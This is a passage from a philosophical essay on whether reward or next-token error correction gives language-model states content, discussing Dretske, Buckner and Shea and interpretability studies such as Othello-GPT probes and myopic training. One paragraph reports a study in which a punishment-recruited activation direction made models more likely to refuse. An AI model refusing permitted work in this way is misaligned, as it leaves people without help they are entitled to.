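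The model in pretraining also receives more information than the objection assumes. After predicting the verb, it gets the real one, "are", as its next input, and attention gives it access to its earlier activations, so it could in principle form a state that registers how surprising "are" was. It receives the token that determines the loss, though not the loss itself. In reinforcement learning with a single score at the end of an answer, the model need not receive even the information that determines its score.

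Butlin's talk is about which systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. He argues that in simple networks trained by reward, the reward comes after the network has processed its input, so it cannot affect that processing. The network therefore doesn't evaluate the input in the way such an experience would require. He may well be right about feelings, but in a learning theory of content, reward matters because it changes later behavior. The rat's food also comes after the press, and it changes what the rat does the next time the light is on.

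### The network and its optimiser

The food a rat eats affects the synapse that connects C to M only through other processes in the rat. So when we say that the rat receives the food, we mean the whole animal, including whatever changes its connections. Perhaps we should treat a language model the same way and count the learner as the network together with the *optimiser*, the part of the training program that changes the weights.

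Turner's *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* recommends calling the trained network a "policy" and treats the learning process as something separate that updates it. This is sensible if we are asking what the network will do after training, but not obviously sensible if we are asking what did the learning.

Butlin's descriptions of training fit only if the optimiser is part of the system. He says that a language model "trains itself" by making a prediction, observing the actual next word and using the difference to calculate changes. He also calls the changes in AlexNet "endogenous", meaning that they come from within. But he says that a process needs outputs that affect the environment in order to produce functions. If the prediction is compared with the real word inside the system, a prediction in pretraining has no such effects. He could reply that it is enough for the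 output to affect the feedback. If that is not enough, the comparison has to be part of the environment, and the changes are no longer endogenous.

There are good reasons to include the optimiser in the system that learns. Developers choose the learning rule before training, but from then on the text, the network's activations and its current weights determine each change to its links. No one chooses the individual changes to get a particular result, as an electrician does when rewiring a heater. Backpropagation also uses the network's own links to calculate how much each unit contributed to the error. Similarly, an experimenter who bred rats to find a new flavour rewarding would have chosen what rewards them, but the rats would still be the ones learning.

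The main reason against including the optimiser is that developers remove it when training ends. We can't remove the corresponding part of a rat so cleanly, but a brain injury can leave a person unable to form new memories while she keeps the beliefs she already had. Similarly, Butlin says that a reinforcement learner frozen after training is still an agent, because its learning still explains its outputs. If history fixes content, removing the optimiser should not take away the content that training gave the network's states.

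### Whether anything corresponds to hunger

Even the larger system, the network with its optimiser, needs a state through which consequences strengthen its links. A tendency to form links that bring about a certain result is enough for what Dretske calls a pure desire. The larger system has such a tendency, because the training rule strengthens whatever makes the actual next token more probable. Taken literally, Dretske's criterion gives it a pure desire for accurate predictions. The network alone has no such tendency, since its links don't change unless something else changes them.

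Hunger does more than this, because it comes and goes. A rat that has eaten its fill learns little from another pellet and stops pressing. A model that has seen a passage many times also learns little from it, because it already predicts the tokens well, so the errors are small and the links hardly change. But the model keeps predicting, so it resembles a hungry rat that has come to expect its food rather than a full one.

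The optimiser's settings don't work like hunger either. Developers usually reduce the learning rate during training, and many optimisers keep running averages of past changes that influence the size of the next one. These affect how much the system learns from an error, but they don't make accurate prediction matter on one occasion and something else on another.

Philosophers who explain desire by reward disagree about which state of the reward system a desire is. Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) starts from Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which says that an organism desires something if its reward system treats that thing as a reward when it arrives. The optimiser comes fairly close to this, since it responds in a fixed way to a match between the prediction and the text. Pober instead identifies a desire with the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding.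 DQN's estimates of future reward look somewhat like such expectations, but pretraining has no clear counterpart. We can calculate the expected loss from a model's own probabilities (0.69 if they are split evenly between two tokens), but the optimiser doesn't use it to determine what to strengthen.

So pretraining satisfies the receptivity clause only if the optimiser is part of the learner and a fixed tendency is enough. A fixed tendency does seem to be enough for a theory of content. If a rat were always hungry, food would still recruit C because C indicated the light, and we would have no reason to think C represented anything different. Such a rat would lack a changing desire that helps to explain why it presses at one time and not another, but this lack matters more to Dretske's explanation of action than to the content of C.

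### Two copies of one network

Two copies of a network could start with the same weights and learn from the same text. The training program corrects one copy with the next-token loss. The other copy makes a guess at each position. The program samples a token from that copy's probabilities and gives a reward only if it matches the actual token in the text. Both copies then get the actual token as their next input.

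If the reward for a correct guess is 1/p(y), where p(y) is the probability the copy gave the real token, the expected changes to the two copies are equal, because the reward cancels the factor p(y) by which the two signals otherwise differ. If the program averages over enough guesses before each change, the copies stay almost identical throughout training. Both will have, for example, a unit that detects plural subjects and raises the probability of "are".

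Someone who thinks a selective output is enough has to treat the two units alike, since each copy learned to produce the same probabilities because of what the same unit indicated. On Butlin's instrumental view, neither copy is an agent, even though one of them learned from reward. That copy's guesses don't affect what it reads next, so it faces a new version of the lever problem at every position. To make it a candidate for agency, we would have to put its guesses into the context and score it over the whole passage. Reinforcement Pre-Training does something like this with the reasoning a model writes before it guesses.

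If only what the network receives can count as reward, neither copy is rewarded, because the guessing copy's scores go to the optimiser. If the learner includes the optimiser, both copies have a fixed tendency to strengthen links that make the real token more probable. That tendency may be enough for receptivity, or the lack of anything like hunger may count against it, but either way the same conclusion applies to both copies.

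A philosopher could argue that only the guessing copy did anything, because only its training involved choosing a token. This is the best argument for a difference between the copies, since a rat presses a bar and does not report a probability of pressing it. But the network computes the same probabilities in both copies, and in the guessing copy a random number generator then picks a token. If the generator is not part of the learner, both copies produce the same output. If it is, the guessing copy does produce something extra, and its reward depends on that token as the rat's food depends on a press. Even so, the unit's link to "are" grew at the same rate in both copies, because the unit was active when the subject was plural.

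Experiments on finished models give some indirect evidence that correction can recruit an internal state much as reward does. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) trained language models on mazes with rewards and punishments, and found a direction in their activations that punishment recruited. Strengthening this direction made the models more uncertain, more likely to refuse and more negative about themselves. The effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. They also appeared in models that had not yet trained on any maze, so both methods drew on a state that already existed. This is recruitment in Dretske's original sense, in which the indicator exists before it is recruited.

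## Theories in which correcting errors, not reward, fixes content

If a network trained on rewards and one trained only on corrections develop the same detector of plural subjects, reward may not be the right requirement for content. Psychologists had reason to doubt reward's importance long before language models, because rats seem to learn their way around a maze before anyone feeds them there.

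### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze for 17 days and counted how often the rats entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day. Another never found any. The third found none until day 11, then found it every day.

In a textbook figure from Macmillan, the rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never did improved only a little. The group that first got food on day 11 resembled the unfed rats until then, but made far fewer errors on day 12, after a single meal. From then on, these rats seem to have made slightly fewer errors than the rats that had always found food. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the maze without reinforcement, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

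This is awkward for Dretske. The natural explanation of day 12 is that the rats already knew where the alleys led and now had a reason to avoid the blind ones. If so, they had states that represented the maze's layout, although no reward had recruited those states to control anything.

Dretske could reply that the rats did get some reward. Even those that never got food improved slightly, so perhaps leaving the maze at the end of a run was mildly rewarding. Weak rewards could have formed the right links, and food could then have made the rats keener to use them. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted as an error the claim that these experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. So the experiment doesn't refute Dretske. But if we can always find some unnoticed reward wherever an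 animal learns, requiring reward no longer excludes much.

He could also say that the states only indicated the layout until day 11, and that the food then recruited them and gave them content. This is consistent with his theory, which explains recruitment by what a state indicated before it represented anything. But it implies that the rats' states acquired their content almost overnight, though the information in them had hardly changed. By the same reasoning, a language model's states would have no content until developers began to train it by reward.

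Third, the states may have inherited a function from an evolved mechanism for learning about places, as an infant's new capacity to recognise a face does from an evolved mechanism on Shea's account. However, their content would then depend partly on evolution, and a language model has no evolved mechanism of this kind.

According to the first reply, weak rewards explain what the unfed rats learned in the first ten days. Another explanation is that the rats came to expect certain things around each corner and adjusted their expectations when they were wrong. Some philosophers think this kind of correction can fix content by itself.

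### Buckner's forward-looking theory

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that Dretske's theory can't both give states definite contents and account realistically for error. If indication requires perfect correlation during learning, a state's content is whatever it perfectly correlated with, but then the animal can't make mistakes until learning is over. Real animals make mistakes throughout learning, and people can keep improving a skill for decades. If indication requires less than perfect correlation, the animal can make mistakes while it learns, but a bird's state may then indicate houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all to some degree. Each of these correlates with reward, so reward doesn't determine which one is the state's content.

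On Buckner's theory, a state's content depends on how error-correcting learning would change it. If a state N currently indicates a cluster of features F in an environment E, its content is the property F+ that such learning would very probably make it indicate better in E, if learning changed it at all. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so a theory based only on her past has trouble explaining why her state meant *cat* rather than *cat or tiger*. But children who make this mistake reliably learn to distinguish the two, so on Buckner's theory her state already meant *cat*, and she misrepresented the tiger.

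Buckner argues that the error signal doesn't have to specify what a state represents. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, they have evidence of a mistake and may give more weight to quacking in future. They only need to compare the features they expected with the ones they found, and no one has to tell them that their state is supposed to represent ducks. This is his answer to the charge that his theory is circular because it defines error by content and content by the correction of error.

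Buckner's main example of the mechanism is Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a neural network that receives a stream of processed sensory input and predicts the stream's next state. Backpropagation then adjusts the network's connections according to the difference between the predicted and actual states. The network has fewer hidden units than inputs, so it can't memorise everything. Prediction errors push it to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes, and the shortage of units pushes it to merge patterns that lead to the same one. Buckner expects the resulting clusters to settle on stable groupings in the environment, which for simple animals are mostly natural kinds.

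Buckner excludes networks that learn from labels, because a person who supplies the label "panda" has already done the work that a theory of content is meant to explain. This rules out AlexNet. When a language model is pretrained, the correct answer is the next token in the text, and Buckner counts such "self-supervised" networks among the promising cases. Butlin groups pretraining with AlexNet's kind of learning, but Buckner considers the difference important.

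The inputs to the hippocampal model already have simple contents, which come from evolution or conditioning, whereas a new language model has no such history. But to detect an error, the system only needs to check whether the expected feature has arrived, and a token's arrival is enough for that. The inputs do not seem to need contents of their own.

Suppose early in training a pattern of activity occurs when the noun nearest the verb is plural. It does not occur for "The keys to the cabinet", so the model gives too much probability to "is". If corrections from such sentences will almost certainly make the pattern respond to the subject instead, on Buckner's theory it already represents a plural subject, and its failure to occur here is a mistake. If training will leave the pattern alone and make the model rely on a different unit, the pattern only ever represented a plural nearest noun.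 Continuing the training would show which is right. A historical theory gives a vague answer at this stage, because the pattern's function is still changing.

Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber used the same strategy in an experiment on ravens. Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching. The researchers wanted to know whether ravens represent *seeing* or only the visible direction of another bird's gaze. They taught ravens to look through a peephole to steal food an experimenter had hidden. Later, the ravens hid their own food in a room with an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven was watching, although they could see no gaze. Buckner argues that the ravens' mental state was about seeing all along, because it could take on a new cue for seeing, but some sceptics are unconvinced.

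The theory is harder to apply to a model whose training is over. Buckner concludes that a frog's state doesn't have the ambitious content *fly* because a frog that snaps at pellets will go on snapping at them forever. A network with fixed weights also goes on making the same mistakes. Buckner denies ambitious contents to any agent that is incapable of improving, so the clause "if learning changed it at all" doesn't rescue the network's content. A defender could say that the network belongs to a larger learner, which includes an optimiser that developers have switched off, and that what matters is what would happen if they switched it on again.

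But a state's content then depends on the text that further training would use. Suppose a model has learned from doctors' notes that use "measles" for both measles and a rarer infection. We make two copies. One will train further on the same notes, and the other on new notes in which laboratory tests separate the diseases. If the environment includes the coming text, then even before that training starts, a state in the second copy may already mean *measles* while its exact duplicate in the first means *measles or the rarer infection*. This reverses the Swampman problem, in which exact duplicates differ in content because of their pasts. It doesn't refute the theory, but it means that pretraining gives a state a definite content only relative to some expected continuation of training.

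### Shea's functions without hunger

Like Dretske, Shea makes content depend on a system's history, but he doesn't require reward in Dretske's sense. On his account, content helps to explain how a system succeeds at a task. An outcome counts as a task if the system produces it robustly and some process has stabilised it.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. Honeybees, for example, dance to direct other bees to food in many different places. An outcome is stabilised if producing it has helped such systems succeed in evolution, helped the organism that produces it persist, or, through learning, helped dispose the system to keep producing it. Shea also allows that deliberate design can give a system a task, although design can't explain where content first came from.

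For Shea, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. A correspondence in structure can also give states content if it helps explain this. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to places close together tend to be active together, and the rat uses this to work out routes, so Shea concludes that the joint activity represents closeness. On this view, whether the rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze had a map with content depends more on how they used it than on whether they got food. If they used it to explore, it could have had content before day 11.

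Of the three ways to stabilise an outcome, only learning could apply to pretraining, since a language model isn't an organism and has no evolutionary history. The most plausible outcome is that the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. It does this for many different inputs, including sentences it has not seen before. It is less clear that it does so under a range of external conditions. A bee may have to find its way in wind, and a rat may find its usual path blocked after it has set out, but a prediction is complete as soon as the model makes it. Any conditions that could help or hinder the prediction reach the model as text. So the outcome is robust, but mostly because the model can handle varied inputs.

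Success stabilises the outcome even though a successful prediction changes almost nothing, because feedback maintains the disposition by correcting departures from it. If the probability of "are" slips from 0.99 to 0.5, the correction when "are" comes next is 50 times as large. Similarly, pellets explain why a well-trained rat keeps pressing, even though it now expects them.

For learning, it seems to be enough that the feedback depends on the output, as it does for the volunteer at the keyboard and for a model trained on the next-token loss. A stricter reader of Shea could insist that an outcome must be an effect on the environment, which a prediction in pretraining doesn't have. The better reading is that accurate prediction is a task of the model on Shea's account, and that a unit represents a plural subject if its correlation with plural subjects explains how the model gets its verbs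 right. This would not make the unit's state a belief, because Shea sets beliefs and desires aside and limits his theory to the simpler representations that cognitive scientists find below the level of conscious thought.

### What predictions and prediction errors represent in the brain

According to *predictive processing* theories, the brain consists of layers of models that predict their own input. Each layer sends a prediction to the layer below, which sends back a *prediction error*, the part of its activity that the prediction did not account for. The higher layer then revises its hypothesis. Suppose you see a dark shape in the hall at night and take it for a burglar. You expect it to move, but it stays still and turns out to have sleeves but no hands. The resulting prediction errors lead your brain to the better hypothesis that the shape is a coat on a hook.

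Many philosophers who discuss these theories say that a brain's models represent the world by resembling its causal structure. This explains how whole models represent, but leaves open what the signals between layers represent. Teleosemantics, which derives content from biological or similar functions, can answer that question. In Ruth Millikan's version, a representation passes between a sender and a receiver whose functions require them to cooperate. The receiver changes what it does in response to the signal, and the content is roughly the condition that must hold for this response to succeed in the normal way.

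A higher layer sends a prediction to a lower layer, which uses it to cancel the activity that the prediction accounts for. This helps the system only if the prediction matches the world, so the prediction represents a state of affairs in the world, such as a coat on a hook. The lower layer sends back a prediction error, which determines how far the higher layer revises its hypothesis. This works only if the error signal matches the gap between the prediction and the facts, so the signal represents that gap. Both kinds of signal can be wrong. For example, a faulty layer might send a large error signal when the prediction was accurate. The signals' functions can come from natural selection, which built the mechanism, or from learning, which shaped the particular responses.

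On these theories, errors in the brain travel between layers during perception. Pretraining also has predictions and errors, but the training program calculates the errors after the network has made its predictions and uses them only to change the weights. If the error of −0.8 from the earlier three-token example represents anything, it represents that the model gave the real token a probability 0.8 too low. The error would have this content because of a function that engineers gave the training program, and none of the network's own activations has the function of carrying the error.

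The theory fits better inside the network. When a model reads "The keys to the cabinet", attention carries information from the position of "keys" to the position where the model predicts the verb, and training adjusts both ends of this connection. The earlier position is the sender, and the later one is the receiver, which raises the probability of "are" when it gets the signal. This usually lowers the loss only if the subject is plural, so the signal represents a plural subject. On this theory, the next-token loss can therefore fix content inside the network, provided that training counts as a source of functions.

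Predictive processing also includes action, which pretraining lacks. A brain can reduce error by changing its hypothesis or by changing the world to fit the hypothesis. On these theories, a person turns on a light by predicting how the movement will feel and then moving so that the prediction comes true. A model in pretraining can't change its training text to fit its predictions. Pretraining therefore corresponds only to the theory's account of perception, and someone who thinks that perception gets its content from its role in action will find the comparison insufficient.

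### Whether correction makes content too cheap

A critic may object that these theories find content almost everywhere, because the simplest statistical methods also learn by correcting errors. Consider a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by multiplying today's by a number b. It starts with b = 0.8. Today is 20°C, so it predicts 16°C, but tomorrow turns out to be 18°C. The program changes b by

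Δb = η × error × today's temperature = 0.001 × 2 × 20 = 0.04

so b becomes 0.84. After a year the forecasts may be quite good. Most people would say that the forecast is about tomorrow's temperature only because someone uses it that way, and that the program itself represents nothing.

To exclude this program, Buckner can say that its errors only change how strongly it responds to today's temperature, not what it responds to, so no state in it is coming to indicate something better. The same is true of the frog, but a hidden unit in a language model can change what it responds to. Buckner can't exclude the program by objecting that a person supplies the answers, because tomorrow's temperature arrives in the same series of measurements.

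This reply doesn't draw a sharp line. If we add a hundred other measurements, the program can shift its reliance from one to another, and if we add a few hidden units, it becomes a small neural network. Buckner could also reply that he ascribes contents to whole agents, and that the program isn't one. But a language model in pretraining may not be an agent either, so that requirement would exclude the case we are trying to decide.

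Shea can reply that once we know the program multiplies one number by another, saying that some part of it represents the weather explains nothing more. A language model, by contrast, has states between its inputs and outputs, and what these states correlate with explains why it succeeds on sentences with different words and constructions. The language model also only does arithmetic, as the critic may point out. But the claim that it has a state for plural subjects would explain why it correctly predicts "are" after both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs that chased the cat", which a list of its multiplications would not.

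A teleosemanticist can point out that nothing in the program has developed to use the forecast, so there is a sender but no receiver. If someone connected the program to a heating system and let a learning rule adjust the two together, the heating system would be the receiver. Some teleosemanticists would accept that the forecast then has a very simple content, as they do for signals in simple organisms. Such content would be easy to acquire, and it would not make the heating system a thinker.

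The objection also applies to Dretske. A program with a button and two lights could keep one number for each light, its tendency to press the button when that light is on. Whenever a press earns a point, the program raises the number for the light that was on. If only presses under the green light earn points, the program soon presses much more often under that light. The program produces the press, the points depend on the light, and the link grows because its input indicates green. If a fixed tendency to strengthen rewarded links is enough for receptivity, all four clauses hold, and the program is as simple as the one that predicts the weather. So content is easy to attain because the theory accepts very simple learners, whether they learn from errors or from rewards. Anyone who wants to exclude them needs a further requirement, such as flexible revision or intermediate states that explain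 success, and can add it to either kind of theory.

The three alternatives treat the clauses of the reinforcement condition as follows.

| Clause | Buckner | Shea | Teleosemantics for predictive processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Replaces it with a prediction of the system's own input | Keeps it, and adds that the outcome must be robust | Replaces it with a signal's effect on its receiver |
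| Contingency | Replaces it: error depends on whether the expected features appear | Keeps it where learning supplies the function | Keeps it in a different form: the receiver's success depends on the condition |
| Credit | Replaces past recruitment with likely future revision | Replaces it: the correlation must explain how the system achieves the outcome | Replaces it: sender and receiver must have functions that require them to cooperate |
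| Receptivity | Replaces desire with the system's ability to detect and correct its own errors | Drops the need for desire, but learning must change the system's own dispositions | Drops it, since natural selection can supply the functions |

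## Experiments on what prediction training makes internal states track

The unit that detects plural subjects has been a simplified example. Researchers have looked for real states of this kind by training networks only to predict what comes next and then examining their activations. These experiments show fairly clearly that some states in small networks indicate conditions never stated in the training data, and that these states affect the predictions. It is harder to show that they affect the predictions *because of* what they indicate, which the credit clause requires.

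### The board behind a list of moves

Much of this work began with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A game transcript lists the squares where the players placed discs, but not which discs changed colour.

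Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. It started with random weights and no information about the board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time in games it had not seen.

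The researchers used probes to test whether the activations carried information about the board. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to identify some condition from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of the squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer of their own misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% when the researchers applied them to an untrained network.

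A powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself, so success with a simple probe would be more convincing. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds when it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. At the best layer, this probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

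The earlier formula for the growth of a link suggests why training would favour this code. A black disc next to an empty square can help make that square a legal move for White, who may be able to trap the disc, but Black can't trap its own disc. Over many games these effects tend to cancel, so a unit that indicates a black disc gains little direct influence over the next move, while one that indicates an opponent's disc is useful in the same way on every turn.

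More recent work suggests that the result does not depend on one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with very similar board features across models.

### Reading a state and changing it

A successful probe shows only that a state indicates something. We can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses the rings to tell its age. Similarly, a network's activations could carry information about a square even if that information has no effect on the network's predictions.

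Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. In another 1,000 positions that legal play can't reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned its responses to the unreachable positions from past games, because no past game contained them.

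Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They also found that the network uses more than the board. From about the middle of a game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares tends to be legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Changing the board state in late positions still changed the predictions, which suggests that several indicators jointly control them.

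An intervention of this kind shows that the network uses the state, but whether learning recruited the state depends on how that use began. If an engineer worked out every weight of Othello-GPT by hand and built an exact copy, every probe and intervention would give the same result in the copy, although learning had recruited nothing in it. We know that the original acquired its board states in training, because an untrained network does not have them. But we need further evidence to show that a state gained control over moves because it indicated the colour of a disc.

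Li and colleagues found some evidence of this in a second model, trained on championship games. They measured how much changing the represented state of each square would affect each model's top prediction. In the model trained on random legal moves, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the predicted move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if the next move depended on strategy. So which states gain control over the prediction seems to depend on what helps to predict the next move in the training games. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the championship model had only about 112,000 games to train on.

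### Distinctions that help only later

A state can also help predict a later token without helping to predict the next one. For example, a process might produce two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor that has lost it can't do better than chance on the third.

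Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from this process and others like it. An observer who sees part of a sequence can calculate how probable it is that the process is in each of its hidden states. The researchers call this list of probabilities a *belief state*, though it need not be a belief in Dretske's sense. If η is the list and the observer then sees token x, the new list is

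η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the process produces x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. Dividing makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The process with the three bits has 36 belief states, because the observer may not know where one group of three ends and the next begins. Many of these states lead to the same prediction of the next token, so a transformer that kept only what it needed for that prediction would merge them. But the distances between the transformer's internal representations of the belief states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the differences between next-token predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The representation was spread over several layers, and the researchers could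 read it only by combining them all.

This example also shows a limit of the formula for a single link. The first bit has no covariance with the third, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. A unit that indicates the first bit therefore cannot gain influence over the prediction of the third through a direct link, but only through another unit that also responds to the second bit. In such cases training recruits indicators in combination, and we can't explain the role of one without the other.

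In another process, Shai and colleagues found that the arrangement of belief states emerged gradually during training. But they did not change the activations to test whether the network used this arrangement, and their processes had only three to five hidden states. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that how far ahead a model's internal states carry information about later tokens depends on the task. Models trained on next-token prediction carried a good deal of information about distant tokens when the task required it, but in text from an artificial grammar this information declined steadily with distance.

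### Cutting off credit from later tokens

Backpropagation can strengthen a state at one position because that state reduces the loss at a later position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much this matters in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by training models without this effect. In their *myopic training*, later positions can still use the states formed at earlier ones, but errors at later positions don't change how the earlier states form.

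The first experiment used an artificial task in which the model reads a series of random numbers. At most positions, the right answer is the current number x, but at some it is the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Calculating sin(10x) as soon as x arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it means a later position doesn't have to calculate ten sines at once. In ordinary training, two-layer transformers learned to calculate it early, even when only 1% of the answers were sums. When 30% were sums, their adjusted loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 after myopic training. A model that always answered 0 would score 1.26.

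This experiment is better evidence of recruitment than a probe or an intervention on a finished network, because the researchers changed how the transformers learned. Transformers trained without credit from later positions did not solve the task, although the same numbers were still available to them.

The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. The researchers trained a network with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The researchers attribute this to features useful for the next token usually being useful later as well. The grammatical number of "keys" is a plausible example. In many sentences the verb comes straight after the subject,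 so a state that indicates a plural noun gets credit for helping to predict the next token. The same state is available when "to the cabinet" separates the noun from its verb.

Credit from later tokens mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights. But the researchers started these models from pretrained checkpoints, in which earlier states had already received such credit, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would have learned without it.

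Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, about six times the increase in the GPT-2 experiment. The two experiments used such different models and texts that it is hard to say why the increase was larger. Probes still identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well after either kind of training. The models needed credit from later tokens to predict the stories well, but not to learn simple syntax.

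### Squares that do not affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues also returned to Othello and divided the training signal for a state at a given position into three parts. The first, direct part comes from the state's effect on the prediction of the next token. The second comes from its effect on predictions of later tokens. The third comes from errors that do not pass through the state but still change it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

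They first trained a network and used probes to find the directions in its activations that indicated the state of each square. They then retrained it from the same starting weights on the same games in the same order, and measured how far each part of the signal moved the activations towards their final form at each step. They compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that do not. The table below gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part.

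| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| From later tokens | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Through shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal clearly helped the network represent the squares that mattered for the next move, but had no clear effect on how it represented the others. The network still learned the others, though less well, because they were useful at later moves and in other games. A learning theory can accommodate this. The rat's C also occurs when the light goes on while the rat is nowhere near the bar, and we explain C's function by the occasions when pressing worked.

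This experiment bears most directly on recruitment of the Othello experiments, because it connects how training changes an internal state with whether the condition that state indicates is useful for prediction. But it measures how the network comes to indicate what is on a square, not how the internal state comes to control moves. Someone who thinks content requires control would want to see how the internal state's effect on moves grows during training.

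### Features at different stages of training

Researchers can also study the growth of control by comparing copies of a language model saved during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared copies of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. To see which features appear, persist or fade, they used a *crosscoder*, a separate network that learns a common set of features from the activations of several copies.

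Early in training, features often responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs (like "arrival"). These changes continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. The researchers also estimated each feature's effect on the model's performance and found that grammatical features gained influence by the end of training, while simple or uninterpretable ones lost it.

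This resembles the shift from a unit that detects plural nearest nouns to one that detects plural subjects, and we would expect it if training kept transferring control to better indicators. But the study covers only one training run on one corpus, and the order of events doesn't show why a feature gained influence. The better indicator may have replaced the worse one because of what it indicated, or something else, such as a gradual reorganisation of the network, may have increased the influence of one and reduced that of the other.

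### Accurate orbits without the law of force

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a network has internal states that track the causes of what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a token. The training data contained 20 billion tokens. The model's predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

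They then trained the model further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets. If it had already learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the other forces, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. The same program found the correct law when it was given the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

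An experiment with Othello gave a similar result. The researchers assigned random yes-or-no labels to boards and trained models to give the right label for a transcript. A model that relies on the board should usually give different answers for different boards. On a measure of this where 1 is perfect, a transformer first trained to predict moves scored 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.84. Prediction training had made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards, and it was especially likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

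These results count against inferring a complete model of the game or the planets from good predictions alone. The earlier interventions still show that Othello-GPT uses its board states to predict moves, since Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it learns something new. The later measurements of direct influence help reconcile the two results, because the network represents every square to some extent but is best at representing those that affect the next move.

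A learning theorist should also expect these results. Training gives control to states that reduce the remaining error, and if two boards allow the same moves, telling them apart doesn't help with the next prediction. Similarly, an indicator of force gains control only if the network predicts the orbit better with it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. They point out that each of the 7,000 intervals in the original experiment began with its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. They therefore gave new networks the coordinates themselves, adding some noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

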